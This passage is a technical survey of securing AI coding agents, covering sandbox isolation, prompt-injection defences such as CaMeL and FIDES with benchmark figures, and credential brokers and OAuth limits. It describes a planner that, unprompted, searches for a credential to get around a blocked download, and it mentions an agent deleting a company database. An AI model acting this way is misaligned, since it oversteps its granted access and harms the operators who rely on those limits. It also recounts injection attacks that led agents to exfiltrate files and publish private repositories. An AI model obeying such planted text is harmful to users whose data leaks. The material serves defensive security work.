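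Choosing from a fixed list avoids having to judge what an unfamiliar shell command will do. But a fixed list would be too restrictive for the build repair, because nobody can write the commands for an unknown fault in advance.

Microsoft handles open-ended work by running a second agent inside the virtual machine, where it has a shell and a credential. One of the five commands starts this agent. This puts reasoning and execution back in the same environment, so whatever compromises the machine also compromises the second agent. The main application stays outside, and the network rules let the machine contact only GitHub and the Copilot model service. Microsoft tested the setup by asking the second agent "What is 2+2?", which it answered in eight seconds. This showed that the agent can reach its model through the restrictions, but not whether the restrictions would withstand an attack.

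### The strength of the wall

A separate harness is only as safe as the barrier between it and the sandbox. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured how well such a barrier prevents attacks. Jing's system divides the work between a planner, a policy check, an executor and an auditor, and each approval covers only the exact bytes that will run. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent's commands ran directly and 7.7% of the time with every protection in place. Without the operating-system sandbox, the protected system's rate would have been 30.8%. The protections also blocked 11.1% of legitimate actions.

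The types of barrier differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls files, memory and devices. Programs get access to these through system calls.

An ordinary container gives code its own view of files and processes, but the code still makes its system calls to the host's kernel. A single flaw in that kernel can let the code escape, which is why *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes standard containers as too weak for agent-written code. However, containers use little memory. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports about 50 MB for an idle container and 200 MB at peak. Running 512 of them at once took 5% of a server's 2 TB of memory.

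**gVisor** runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between the container and the host. This kernel handles the container's system calls and exposes much less of the host's kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026) measured an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new TCP connection. A call to the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so the delay adds at most 1%. Sequential file reads took about 20% to 40% longer. The paper considers this harmless because its agents spend most of their time waiting for the model, but a build reads many files and would be slowed more. *Sandlock* (2026) reports that gVisor can also cause compatibility problems for build tools that depend on unusual details of system calls.

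A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel and simulated hardware. Code that takes over that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine. Kata Containers and Amazon's Firecracker work this way. *Tracekit Box* runs each job in a separate Firecracker machine, on the grounds that no stronger barrier starts quickly enough for this. Vendors advertise very short start-up times, such as milliseconds for Vercel's virtual machines, but without a published test. Even a short delay can matter for small jobs. *Sandlock* points out that setting up a container or microVM may be excessive for a Python call that lasts 50 milliseconds.

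Anthropic isolates the code Claude runs with gVisor in its chat product and with a full virtual machine in Cowork. The security firm Pluto Security found that the Managed Agents sandbox also runs on gVisor. Code there has administrator rights inside the container, and Linux's system call filter is off. Pluto Security considers this a deliberate choice, because gVisor already intercepts those calls, but it means that gVisor itself is the security boundary.

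Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents exploited bugs and misconfigurations to escape containers and virtual machines. Their system, Airlock, puts the agent in one virtual machine and the program that enforces the rules in another. The processor protects each machine's memory from the other and from the host, so the rules should hold even if the agent takes over its own machine and the host. The second machine controls the agent's only outside connections, a file system and a network socket.

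On a development board that approximates the intended hardware, Airlock slowed file access and small network messages by less than 15%, but cut network bandwidth by half or more. The lower bandwidth would slow the build repair's downloads from the mirror. Airlock also depends on the second machine correctly handling everything the agent sends it. Anthropic's experience suggests that this dependence deserves attention, because the hypervisors and gVisor it uses have been dependable, but a network proxy it wrote itself failed.

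Stronger isolation also makes it harder for defenders to see what the agent is doing. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their security software could not inspect activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Hostile results and legitimate tools

Isolating the sandbox does not filter its output by meaning. If a malicious library prints an instruction in its build log, `execute` returns the instruction and the model reads it, just as it would have in the single-container design.

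A misled model can do harm without leaving the sandbox. In the build repair, it could add a backdoor to the payments code and push it to fix-build. The harness would pass on the request, the repository host would accept it, and only the person who reviews the change could stop it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats sandboxing and permissions as controls that fail independently. An unauthorised destructive action can happen inside an intact sandbox, and an approval rule cannot contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

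A security researcher outside Anthropic demonstrated the problem in Cowork. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's API. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The virtual machine worked correctly, and the proxy allowed the upload because Cowork needs that API. Anthropic now checks that such requests carry the virtual machine's own session token.

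Separation can even create a new route between environments. Managed Agents lets one model use several sandboxes, which is useful when one has web access and another holds private source code. The sandboxes may have no network connection to each other, but the model reads text from both and sends commands to both. A hostile web page could contain instructions for the model to copy code from the private sandbox into a web request made from the other. Blocking that route requires controlling which text can influence which tool call, as designs that quarantine hostile text aim to do.

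## Keeping untrusted data from steering the agent's plan

Even with the harness outside the sandbox, an ordinary agent uses one model both to read what its tools return and to choose the next tool call. Several designs split the reasoning component into a part that chooses actions and never reads untrusted text, and a part that reads that text but has no tools.

Agents still need this protection because training alone has not made models immune to prompt injection. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites results from the Gray Swan IPI Arena, a prompt-injection test in which 272,000 attacks succeeded against all 13 frontier models tested, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 against a model with the lowest rate has a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

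### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, because Willison assumes that it could "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is an ordinary program, sits between them and stores the untrusted text in variables.

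Suppose the operator of the build repair asks for a summary of issue 4127:

1. The privileged model requests the issue. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and tells the privileged model only the variable's name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model requests that `$VAR2` be shown to the operator, and the controller displays the text.

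The privileged model never receives any part of the issue or its summary. Willison allows one exception, for answers the controller can verify. If the quarantined model has to classify the fault as "missing library", "compile error" or "failing test", the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of these and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker can also use the text to manipulate the user, for example by persuading them to paste private data into a website.

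### Fixing the plan before reading anything

In plan-then-execute, a planner turns the request into a list of steps before any tool has returned outside data. An executor, which can be a smaller model or plain code, then carries out the steps. Text injected into the data cannot add or reorder steps, a property that *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) calls control-flow integrity. An executor that is a model and reads the injected text could still misuse a tool within a step, so the paper recommends giving it only the tools the current step needs. The paper also describes an optional verifier, a person or program that reviews the plan before it runs.

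A fixed plan doesn't protect the data that passes from one step to the next. In an example from Del Rosario and colleagues, an agent finds a company report on the web, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. Whoever controls the web page can put a phishing message in that email even if the agent follows its plan exactly.

The two-model pattern has the same gap. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps correctly, but the quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has added text to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead.

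### CaMeL's program, interpreter and labels

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and designed CaMeL to close it. Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. These labels record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against a policy, then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

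To see how the labels work, suppose the operator also wants the agent to post a summary of the fault on issue 4127, and has added that permission to the manifest. The build team and some outside contractors can read the issue, but only the build team can read the build log. A badly written script has printed a deployment token in the log. Someone with a contractor's account adds a comment telling the agent to include any tokens it can find in its summary.

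The privileged model sees the operator's request and the list of tools, but not the comment. For the summary it writes:

```
issue   = read_issue(4127)
log     = run_build("payments")
summary = query_quarantined_llm(
              "Summarise the fault", [issue, log])
post_comment(4127, summary)
```

The company's policy allows `post_comment` only if the issue number comes from the operator and everyone who can read the issue is permitted to read the text.

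| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `issue` | Anyone who can comment | Build team, contractors |
| `log` | The build, including outside libraries | Build team |
| `summary` | All of the above | Build team |

The first two lines only gather data, and the policy allows them. On the third line, the quarantined model reads the comment, follows its instruction and copies the token into the summary. The summary inherits the sources of both inputs, and its permitted readers are the people who may read both inputs: {build team, contractors} ∩ {build team} = {build team}.

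The interpreter blocks the fourth line. The issue number is allowed because it came from the operator's request, but posting would show the text to the build team and the contractors, and the contractors may not read it. If the comment had instead contained an instruction to open a settings file and post a token from it, the attack would have failed without any policy, because no line of the program opens that file.

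The interpreter would refuse the same call even if the summary were harmless, because the labels record where a value came from, not what it contains. The operator could read the summary and approve it, or the program could summarise only the issue. In the second case, an attacker could still put false statements in the summary, but it would contain no token from the log.

All this assumes that the privileged model's prompt contains no untrusted data, which takes some care to ensure with coding agents. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) treats a repository's README, skill files and AGENTS.md as untrusted. The harness automatically loads AGENTS.md, which is an instruction file. If that file goes into the planner's prompt, anyone who can change it can influence the plan before the first line runs.

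The interpreter also has gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes two that Garby and colleagues identified. When untrusted data determines which branch of a program runs, a variable whose value depends on that branch can keep a trusted label. And when CaMeL retries a failed program, the pattern of refusals can leak information.

### FIDES and the label on the context

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the planner chooses one action at a time. It labels every piece of data with its integrity, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and its set of permitted readers. The operation ⊔ combines labels so that anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted (T ⊔ U = U) and the reader sets intersect, as in CaMeL.

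The planner's context also has a label, which covers everything the planner has read. If a tool result would make that label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, have a quarantined model extract information from it, or open it. Opening the variable adds its text to the context, which is untrusted from then on.

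Before a tool call, FIDES can apply two rules:

- **Consequential actions.** The call runs only if the context that produced it and the arguments are all trusted. A policy can exempt some arguments, such as the text of a message.
- **Confidentiality.** Data with permitted readers *S* may go to recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*.

In the build repair, if the planner opens the issue and reads the hostile comment, its context becomes untrusted. FIDES then blocks both posting the summary and pushing to fix-build. If the planner passes the summary along without reading it, the decision to post is still trusted, and the confidentiality rule stops the token at the same call as in CaMeL.

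The planner can get limited information about untrusted data without reading it by querying the quarantined model and restricting the form of the answer. A yes or no carries 1 bit, and a choice among four causes of failure carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, both too little to hold an instruction. FIDES records the form of the answer in the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject free text.

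The guarantee covers only direct flows of data. If the agent posts a comment only when the log contains a certain word, anyone who sees the comment learns something about the log. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean forbidding almost every public action once the agent has read anything secret.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these designs, has 97 user tasks across four settings and a set of attacker goals, such as making a payment. Each test plants an instruction in data that a tool will return, runs the agent, and checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

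Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with them on. The 21 succeeded because the planner can choose to open a variable. Stopping every attack also depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked every field that any AgentDojo attack uses as untrusted, but a real operator has no list of the fields attackers will use.

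| Tasks completed, GPT-4o, no attack | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, an agent with no protection completes 84.3% of tasks, a basic agent with policies completes 41.9%, and FIDES completes 50.0% under the same policies. The paper's headline result, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, compares it with the agent under those policies. FIDES completes 34 points fewer than the agent with no protection. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with policies grew to 16%.

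Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this comparison is unfair to FIDES, because in real products a person must approve each consequential action an unprotected agent takes. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that tells the planner about the labels and policies.

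The newest figures for CaMeL come from reruns by other researchers. In November 2026, Xu, Liu and Nakayama ran several defences on 15 open-weight models for their paper *CapLite* (2026). The defences included IPIGuard, a plan-then-execute system that lays out its tool calls before it reads any results, and their own design, CapLite.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
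|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.66% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| IPIGuard | 3.12% | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0.00% | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL's 0.14% is 20 attacks out of 13,935. Its completion rate is low largely because the models often failed to write a program that would run. Granite-4.2-8B failed to do so in 68% of runs, and each attempt to fix the program used more tokens. Thirteen of the 15 models are small, with at most 12 billion parameters, so a stronger planner would probably do better.

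Two other 2026 reruns of CaMeL found that almost no attacks succeeded, but they reported different task completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded and that CaMeL completed 29.9% of tasks when there was no attack. *Kairos* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.4% and a completion rate of 40.4% in one configuration. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. The reruns support that claim for blocking attacks but not for completing tasks.

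### Plans that have to adapt

The completion rates are low because an agent often has to look at something before it can know what to do next. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent. They make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. The build repair is also data-dependent, since the error message determines which file needs changing.

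One response is to write a plan that allows for the uncertainty. A program for the build repair could have the quarantined model propose a change based on the log and the source code, apply the change, run the build again, and repeat these steps up to ten times. This fixes the steps in advance but does not restrict what the changes contain. The approach doesn't help if the repair needs a tool that the planner did not anticipate. CaMeL's restricted language also limits what the plan can express. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), its programs cannot define their own functions.

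Agents that operate a screen are a harder case, because the planner cannot predict what each page will look like. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write a program with a branch for every situation it could foresee. At each branch, a quarantined model checks the screen to determine, for example, whether a login page is open. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

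Foerster and colleagues tested this design, CaMeL-NOVA, on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete unprotected, CaMeL-NOVA completed only 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again with the whole history at every step.

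Another approach is to replan as the task unfolds, without letting the planner read untrusted text. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) covers the untrusted parts of the screen with labelled placeholders. At each step, the planner receives the covered screen and writes a small program for the next action only. The program specifies in advance what information it needs from the hidden text and how it may use that information. If the task is to copy a customer's review into a product's description field, the review can supply the text to type but cannot change which field it goes into.

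Secure-CUA recovers nearly all of the performance lost with the screen version of CaMeL. In attack-free runs on 400 web tasks with three 2026 frontier models, Secure-CUA succeeded 53.55% of the time, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for the screen version of CaMeL. The case for its security is a formal argument, which assumes that the system has correctly marked everything an attacker could control.

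Some tasks need no adaptation. Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent comments or votes on websites that contain injected instructions. Between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks diverted an ordinary agent, depending on the model and the website, but none diverted PRUDENTIA. With every model, PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, because its planner never received the text that had disrupted the ordinary agent.

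### False data in a permitted action

A plan with branches allows a new kind of attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker can use false data to send the agent down a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation, without adding any instructions. Checks that compared several views of the same page did not reliably stop this.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 74 test cases, branch steering succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against CaMeL-NOVA, so the fixed plan gave almost no protection against it. However, CaMeL-NOVA leaves out CaMeL's policies, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to, and the same click might open a preview or confirm a payment.

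Their remedy, COBRA, checks the web requests that the clicks cause. Before the agent sees any page, the planner assigns each branch the sites, operations and values it may use, and a proxy outside the agent enforces these limits. COBRA blocked every attack in their benchmark, and the agent kept 97% of its performance on tasks without attacks. COBRA does not check whether a branch's condition is true or how many times the agent repeats a permitted operation. For sites without an approved description of their operations, it can restrict only which hosts the agent contacts.

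CapLite is stricter with text-based tools. It runs an action that changes something only if every argument that decides whom or what the action affects appears word for word in the user's request. With the altered bill that got past TraceGrant, CapLite would have asked the user to confirm the account number, because it was in the bill and not in the request. Users therefore face more questions. Xu and colleagues counted each unanswered question as a failed task, and these made up 8% to 12% of CapLite's failures when there was no attack.

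Neither system constrains free text such as the body of a message. In the build repair, the repository and branch can come from the operator, but the code change must come from a model that has read the issue and the log. A policy that required the change to be trusted would stop a backdoor, but it would also stop every legitimate repair, so these designs still depend on the person who reviews the change.

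### Who writes the labels and policies

CaMeL's users have to specify and maintain its policies. Debenedetti and colleagues list this among its limitations, and Willison writes that it makes him "deeply nervous" because he still finds access rules hard to think through after two decades of work on application security.

Kolluri and colleagues consider the two FIDES rules sufficient for most practical cases, so an operator mainly has to decide which tools are consequential and which send data out. CapLite derives even these classifications from the tools' own descriptions. If a tool's name and description both begin with verbs such as "get" or "search", CapLite treats it as read-only, while "send" or "pay" marks it as one that changes something. CapLite refuses any tool it cannot classify. This works only if the descriptions are accurate, which an operator cannot assume for tools from unknown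 MCP servers.

Data is harder to label. An email's sender and recipients give a reasonable list of permitted readers, but a web page or an issue tracker may mix trusted and untrusted text in one result. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that attacks presenting false data as trusted data succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that held ordinary injections to 0.7% or less. The code that fetches the data should therefore label each field, so that a model doesn't have to work out which parts to trust.

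When a policy refuses a legitimate action, someone has to approve it. PRUDENTIA reduces these interruptions by letting the user endorse a piece of data once. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can endorse the email instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, this and the planner's knowledge of the policies cut the number of approvals on AgentDojo from 36.8 to 19.2, while task completion fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. But an endorsement covers more than a single approval does, so a user who endorses the email without reading it authorises all ten jobs without knowing what they are.

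### A planner that oversteps by itself

All of these designs protect the planner from outside text but assume that it will otherwise behave as intended. Kolluri and colleagues state that their system does not address a planner's own errors, such as misunderstanding the task.

Suppose the planner in the build repair can't get version 4.2 from the mirror and decides, with no attacker involved, to look for a credential that would let it download the library elsewhere. It writes code that opens a settings file and uses the token it finds there. The decision is labelled trusted because it came from the operator's request and the planner's own reasoning. FIDES's integrity rule would allow the action, since it checks only whether untrusted text could have influenced the action, and none did here. The deletion of PocketOS's database was similar in that none of the accounts mentions an injected instruction.

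The confidentiality rule still helps a little. If only the build team may read the token, the planner can't send it to an outside website. But the rule doesn't stop the planner from using the token on the service it was made for, because that service is a permitted reader.

As Foerster and colleagues point out, a person can also inspect a complete plan before it runs, which gives them a chance to catch the problem early. With CaMeL, a reviewer or a program could compare every line of the plan with the scope manifest and find the one that opens the settings file. FIDES and Secure-CUA choose one action at a time, so there is no complete plan to review, and the check has to happen at each tool call. If the planner cannot reach a usable token, it cannot carry out the plan.

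## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

In most deployments the agent can reach a usable token, because it inherits whatever logins the developer already has. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists keys for remote logins, GitHub personal access tokens, cloud profiles and tokens for publishing packages. All of these are bearer credentials, which means anyone who has a copy of one can use it from any machine for anything it permits.

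### A key in the sandbox

The easiest way to give the build-repair agent access to the repository host is to put a token in an environment variable, a named value that programs in the sandbox can read. Git needs the token, but every library's install script and the model can read it too. Once the model reads it, the token is also in the context and the session log. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that conversation histories, logs and memory stores exist to retain data, which makes it hard to find every copy afterwards.

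Hiding the variable from some tools can leave it exposed through others. Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs the agent automatically on issues and proposed code changes, removed secrets from the environment of its shell commands. VPNCentral's *Microsoft Warns Claude Code GitHub Action Could Leak CI/CD Secrets* reports that Microsoft found the file-reading tool lacked this protection and could still expose the key.

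Many credential leaks happen without an attacker. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and ran the suspicious ones with marked fake credentials. They found 520 skills (3.1%) that leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 by design. In the careless group, 73.5% of the problems were debugging messages that printed a secret. This might be a small lapse in an ordinary program, but an agent's harness passes printed output to the model, and an attacker can later extract the secret through prompt injection. Deleting the secret from the original skill often came too late, because more than 50 independent copies still contained it.

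Configuration files for MCP servers are another common place for keys. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid, and notes that popular setup guides tell users to put them there. More than 64% of the leaked credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

Build environments are especially exposed to credential theft. GitGuardian also analysed data from 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, a worm that spread through software packages and stole credentials. They held 33,185 different secrets, and 59% of the machines were servers that build and test code automatically, like the one where the build repair would run.

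### One request through a credential broker

A credential broker holds the real token outside the sandbox and attaches it to approved requests. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* documents one for Hermes, an open-source agent. With a similar broker, the build-repair agent would read issue 4127 as follows:

1. Before the run, the broker creates a random placeholder, `ph-83c1`, and records that it stands for the tracker's token. The sandbox gets the placeholder in the variable where the tracker client expects a token.
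2. The client sends a GET request for `/issues/4127` with the placeholder in its `Authorization` header. The request goes to the broker, which decrypts it as an egress proxy does.
3. The broker checks the host, method and path against its rules.
4. It replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request over its own encrypted connection.
5. The tracker returns the issue, and the broker passes it to the sandbox.

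If the agent tries to post a comment, the broker rejects the request at step 3 and never uses the token. If a malicious library copies the placeholder to an outside server, whoever controls that server gets a string that works only through this broker.

The broker should replace the placeholder only where the service expects a login. If it also replaced placeholders in the body of a request, an agent with permission to comment could post `ph-83c1` on the issue, and the broker would publish the real token. A service might also repeat the token in an error message, so the broker in Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), *CapSeal*, removes credentials from responses.

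Jin and colleagues tested their broker with scripted prompts that tried to make an agent reveal an API key. The key leaked in every run when the agent held it and in none when the broker did. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request on a local connection. The tests provide much less evidence about whether the broker prevents misuse, because no unauthorised request succeeded even in the setups without a broker.

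Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's broker from inside its sandbox. They searched the environment variables and 12 places where credentials are usually stored, and sent requests to three services that return whatever they receive. None of the 16 checks found a leak, and a request to GitHub succeeded although the code that made it held no token. With another service, the token stayed secret but the connection failed and the agent could not do its work, because somebody had configured the token as a header when the service expected it in the web address.

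### Ways of attaching the credential

Products differ in what they leave in the sandbox. Anthropic uses two patterns in Managed Agents, one for git and one for MCP tools.

| Pattern | Used in | What the sandbox holds | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access built into a resource at setup | Managed Agents, for git | A repository copy in which push and pull already work | Covers only that resource |
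| Vault reached through a session token | Managed Agents, for MCP tools | No service credential | Covers only calls that go through the tool proxy |
| Placeholder | Hermes | A stand-in for each token | Cannot replace a key that signs requests |
| Header injection | Vercel, Cloudflare, LangSmith | Nothing | Any program in the sandbox can use the access |

Managed Agents uses the repository's token to clone the git repository when the sandbox starts and connects the clone to the repository host, so the agent never handles the token. An operator who adopts this approach should check where the token is stored, because git can save it as part of the repository's address in a settings file that every program in the sandbox can read.

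For MCP tools, Anthropic keeps users' credentials in a vault. The model's tool call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy looks up the matching credential, calls the outside service and returns the result. Even the harness never receives the credential, so a bug in the harness cannot reveal it.

With header injection, the program sends a request without a credential and the network layer adds one. *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) describes a rule that adds a GitHub token only to requests for certain paths. The proxy can also fetch a fresh token from the operator's own service, and it rejects the request if that service fails. A placeholder offers slightly more protection than plain injection when a neighbouring container can also reach the broker, because that container's requests would have to include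 the placeholder. It adds little protection within the sandbox, where every program can read it.

Neither placeholders nor injected headers work for every login. Amazon's cloud service, for example, requires the client to sign each request with a secret key that it never sends, so the broker has no string to replace and would have to sign the request itself. Hermes shows a warning but still starts with such keys in the sandbox. Database logins are another gap, because they usually don't use HTTP. GitGuardian reports that connection strings for PostgreSQL, a common database, make up 14% of the secrets in MCP configuration files.

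Where a broker does cover a service, it also protects against tools that bypass the gateway checking their calls. *aiAuthZ* (2026) compares three ways to stop an agent's built-in tools from doing this. Scanning the configuration is the weakest, forcing all outbound traffic through the gateway is stronger, and using a broker is the strongest, because a tool that avoids the gateway then has no credential to use.

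### Limiting the credential itself

A broker hides the token but does not reduce what the token permits. An operator can limit the damage by choosing a weaker credential.

A short-lived token gives a thief less time to use it. If the build-repair token lasts an hour and somebody steals it at a random moment, the thief has half an hour on average. But expiry does little against an agent that misuses its own token during the run, because the damage can be done long before the token expires. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, took nine seconds, according to heise online.

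A separate token for each run lets the operator trace a request to its run and cut off that run without affecting others. Cloudflare lets a broker look up a different token for each sandbox, and an operator can replace a token without restarting the sandbox.

A token limited to the payments repository would keep the agent out of billing even if the network rules had a mistake. Anthropic objects that narrow permissions rest on an assumption about what the model can't do with a limited token, and that this assumption weakens as models improve. That is a good reason to keep even a narrow token out of the sandbox, but it doesn't justify giving the broker a broad one, because the agent's requests through the broker would then carry that broad authority.

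A token can include the name of the service it is for, so that other services refuse it. If the tracker leaks a token meant for it, the thief cannot use that token at the repository host.

The service can require **proof of possession**, meaning the sender must show that it holds a private key as well as the token. A copied token is then useless on its own.

### OAuth standards for limited tokens

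OAuth is the usual standard for letting a program use a user's account without their password. An authorization server checks the request and issues an access token, which the program presents to the service. Several extensions to OAuth provide the limits above.

Token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a program trade one token for another. The request can identify both the person on whose behalf the program acts, called the subject, and the program itself, called the actor. For the build repair, a simplified request would be:

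```
request type:   token exchange
subject token:  identifies the operator
actor token:    identifies this agent run
resource:       https://git.internal/
scope:          write access to payments
```

Here `scope` is OAuth's name for a token's permissions. The new token can identify both the operator and the run, so the repository host can record that the agent made the change for the operator. If the agent used the operator's own token, the log would show only the operator. The exchange does not guarantee a narrow token, because the authorization server sets the permissions, and a carelessly configured server could grant everything the operator may do.

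The `resource` line in the request, defined in RFC 8707 (resource indicators), names the service the token is for. The authorization server writes that service into the token as its audience, and the service has to reject tokens with a different audience. The protection fails if the authorization server ignores the line or the service skips the check.

DPoP (RFC 9449) adds proof of possession. The client creates a key pair, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. With every request, the client sends a statement signed with the private key, containing the request's method and address, the time and a number it uses only once. The service checks that the signature is valid and that the key matches the token. If the token leaks through a log, whoever finds it cannot sign new requests without the private key.

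This works against a thief outside the sandbox only if the private key stays secret. A key stored next to the token is as easy to steal as the token itself, so the broker should hold the key. The statement also doesn't cover the body of a request, so DPoP cannot distinguish a push to fix-build from a push to main.

Ganesan goes further and proposes keeping a separate key for each agent and service in secure hardware. The harness takes the service's identity from the live connection, so an injected instruction can't change it by altering the model's output. A person signs a statement of what each key may be used for and approves risky actions individually. Ganesan has not built a full implementation, so there are no measurements of how well this works.

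### The Model Context Protocol's rule on passing tokens

MCP servers often stand between the agent and another service. Suppose the MCP server for the company's tracker also shows the code change linked to an issue, which it has to fetch from the repository host. The agent's client presents a token meant for the tracker server. In the simplest design, the server would forward that same token to the repository host.

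The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026, requires a server to accept only tokens issued for it and never to pass them on. To call another service, the server needs a separate token from that service's authorization server. Clients must also name the intended server in the `resource` parameter. This rule dates from June 2025, but according to WorkOS (2026), many implementations and guides still omit it. WorkOS describes the July revision as current as of September.

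The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains why a service should reject tokens meant for another service. If the repository host accepted tokens meant for the tracker, anyone who took over the tracker server could access the repository host with the tokens sent to that server. The host's log might also attribute requests to the wrong program, and an agent could use its tracker token directly at the host, bypassing any limits that the tracker server applies.

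The rule is clear about what a server must not do but gives less guidance on how it should get the second token. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) noted in May that the specification left this to each developer and that companies were improvising. Token exchange is a natural choice, with the operator as subject and the tracker server as actor. But authorization is optional in MCP, and many servers don't use OAuth. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers in which 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth.

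### Misusing authority without stealing it

Even with a perfect broker, the agent can still use the credential. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a company's system folder, where it recorded statistics. A user asked it to save output under the name of the billing file in the same folder. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. As quoted in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), such a program "serves two masters" and cannot keep their authority separate.

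An agent has the same problem when it uses its operator's authority to act on text from somebody else. Ganesan recounts a 2025 case in which a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository caused an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The attacker never had the agent's token, which gave access to every repository the user could reach. Microsoft (2026) found an issue containing a hidden instruction for an agent that could read a repository and propose changes to it. Someone without write access could have used the agent to try to plant malicious code.

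Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding a broker, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum score of 25. The score fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for prompt injection, and only from 20 to 15 for a connection with too many permissions. They based these scores on judgement rather than measurement, but the order is plausible because a broker hides secrets and does not choose the agent's actions.

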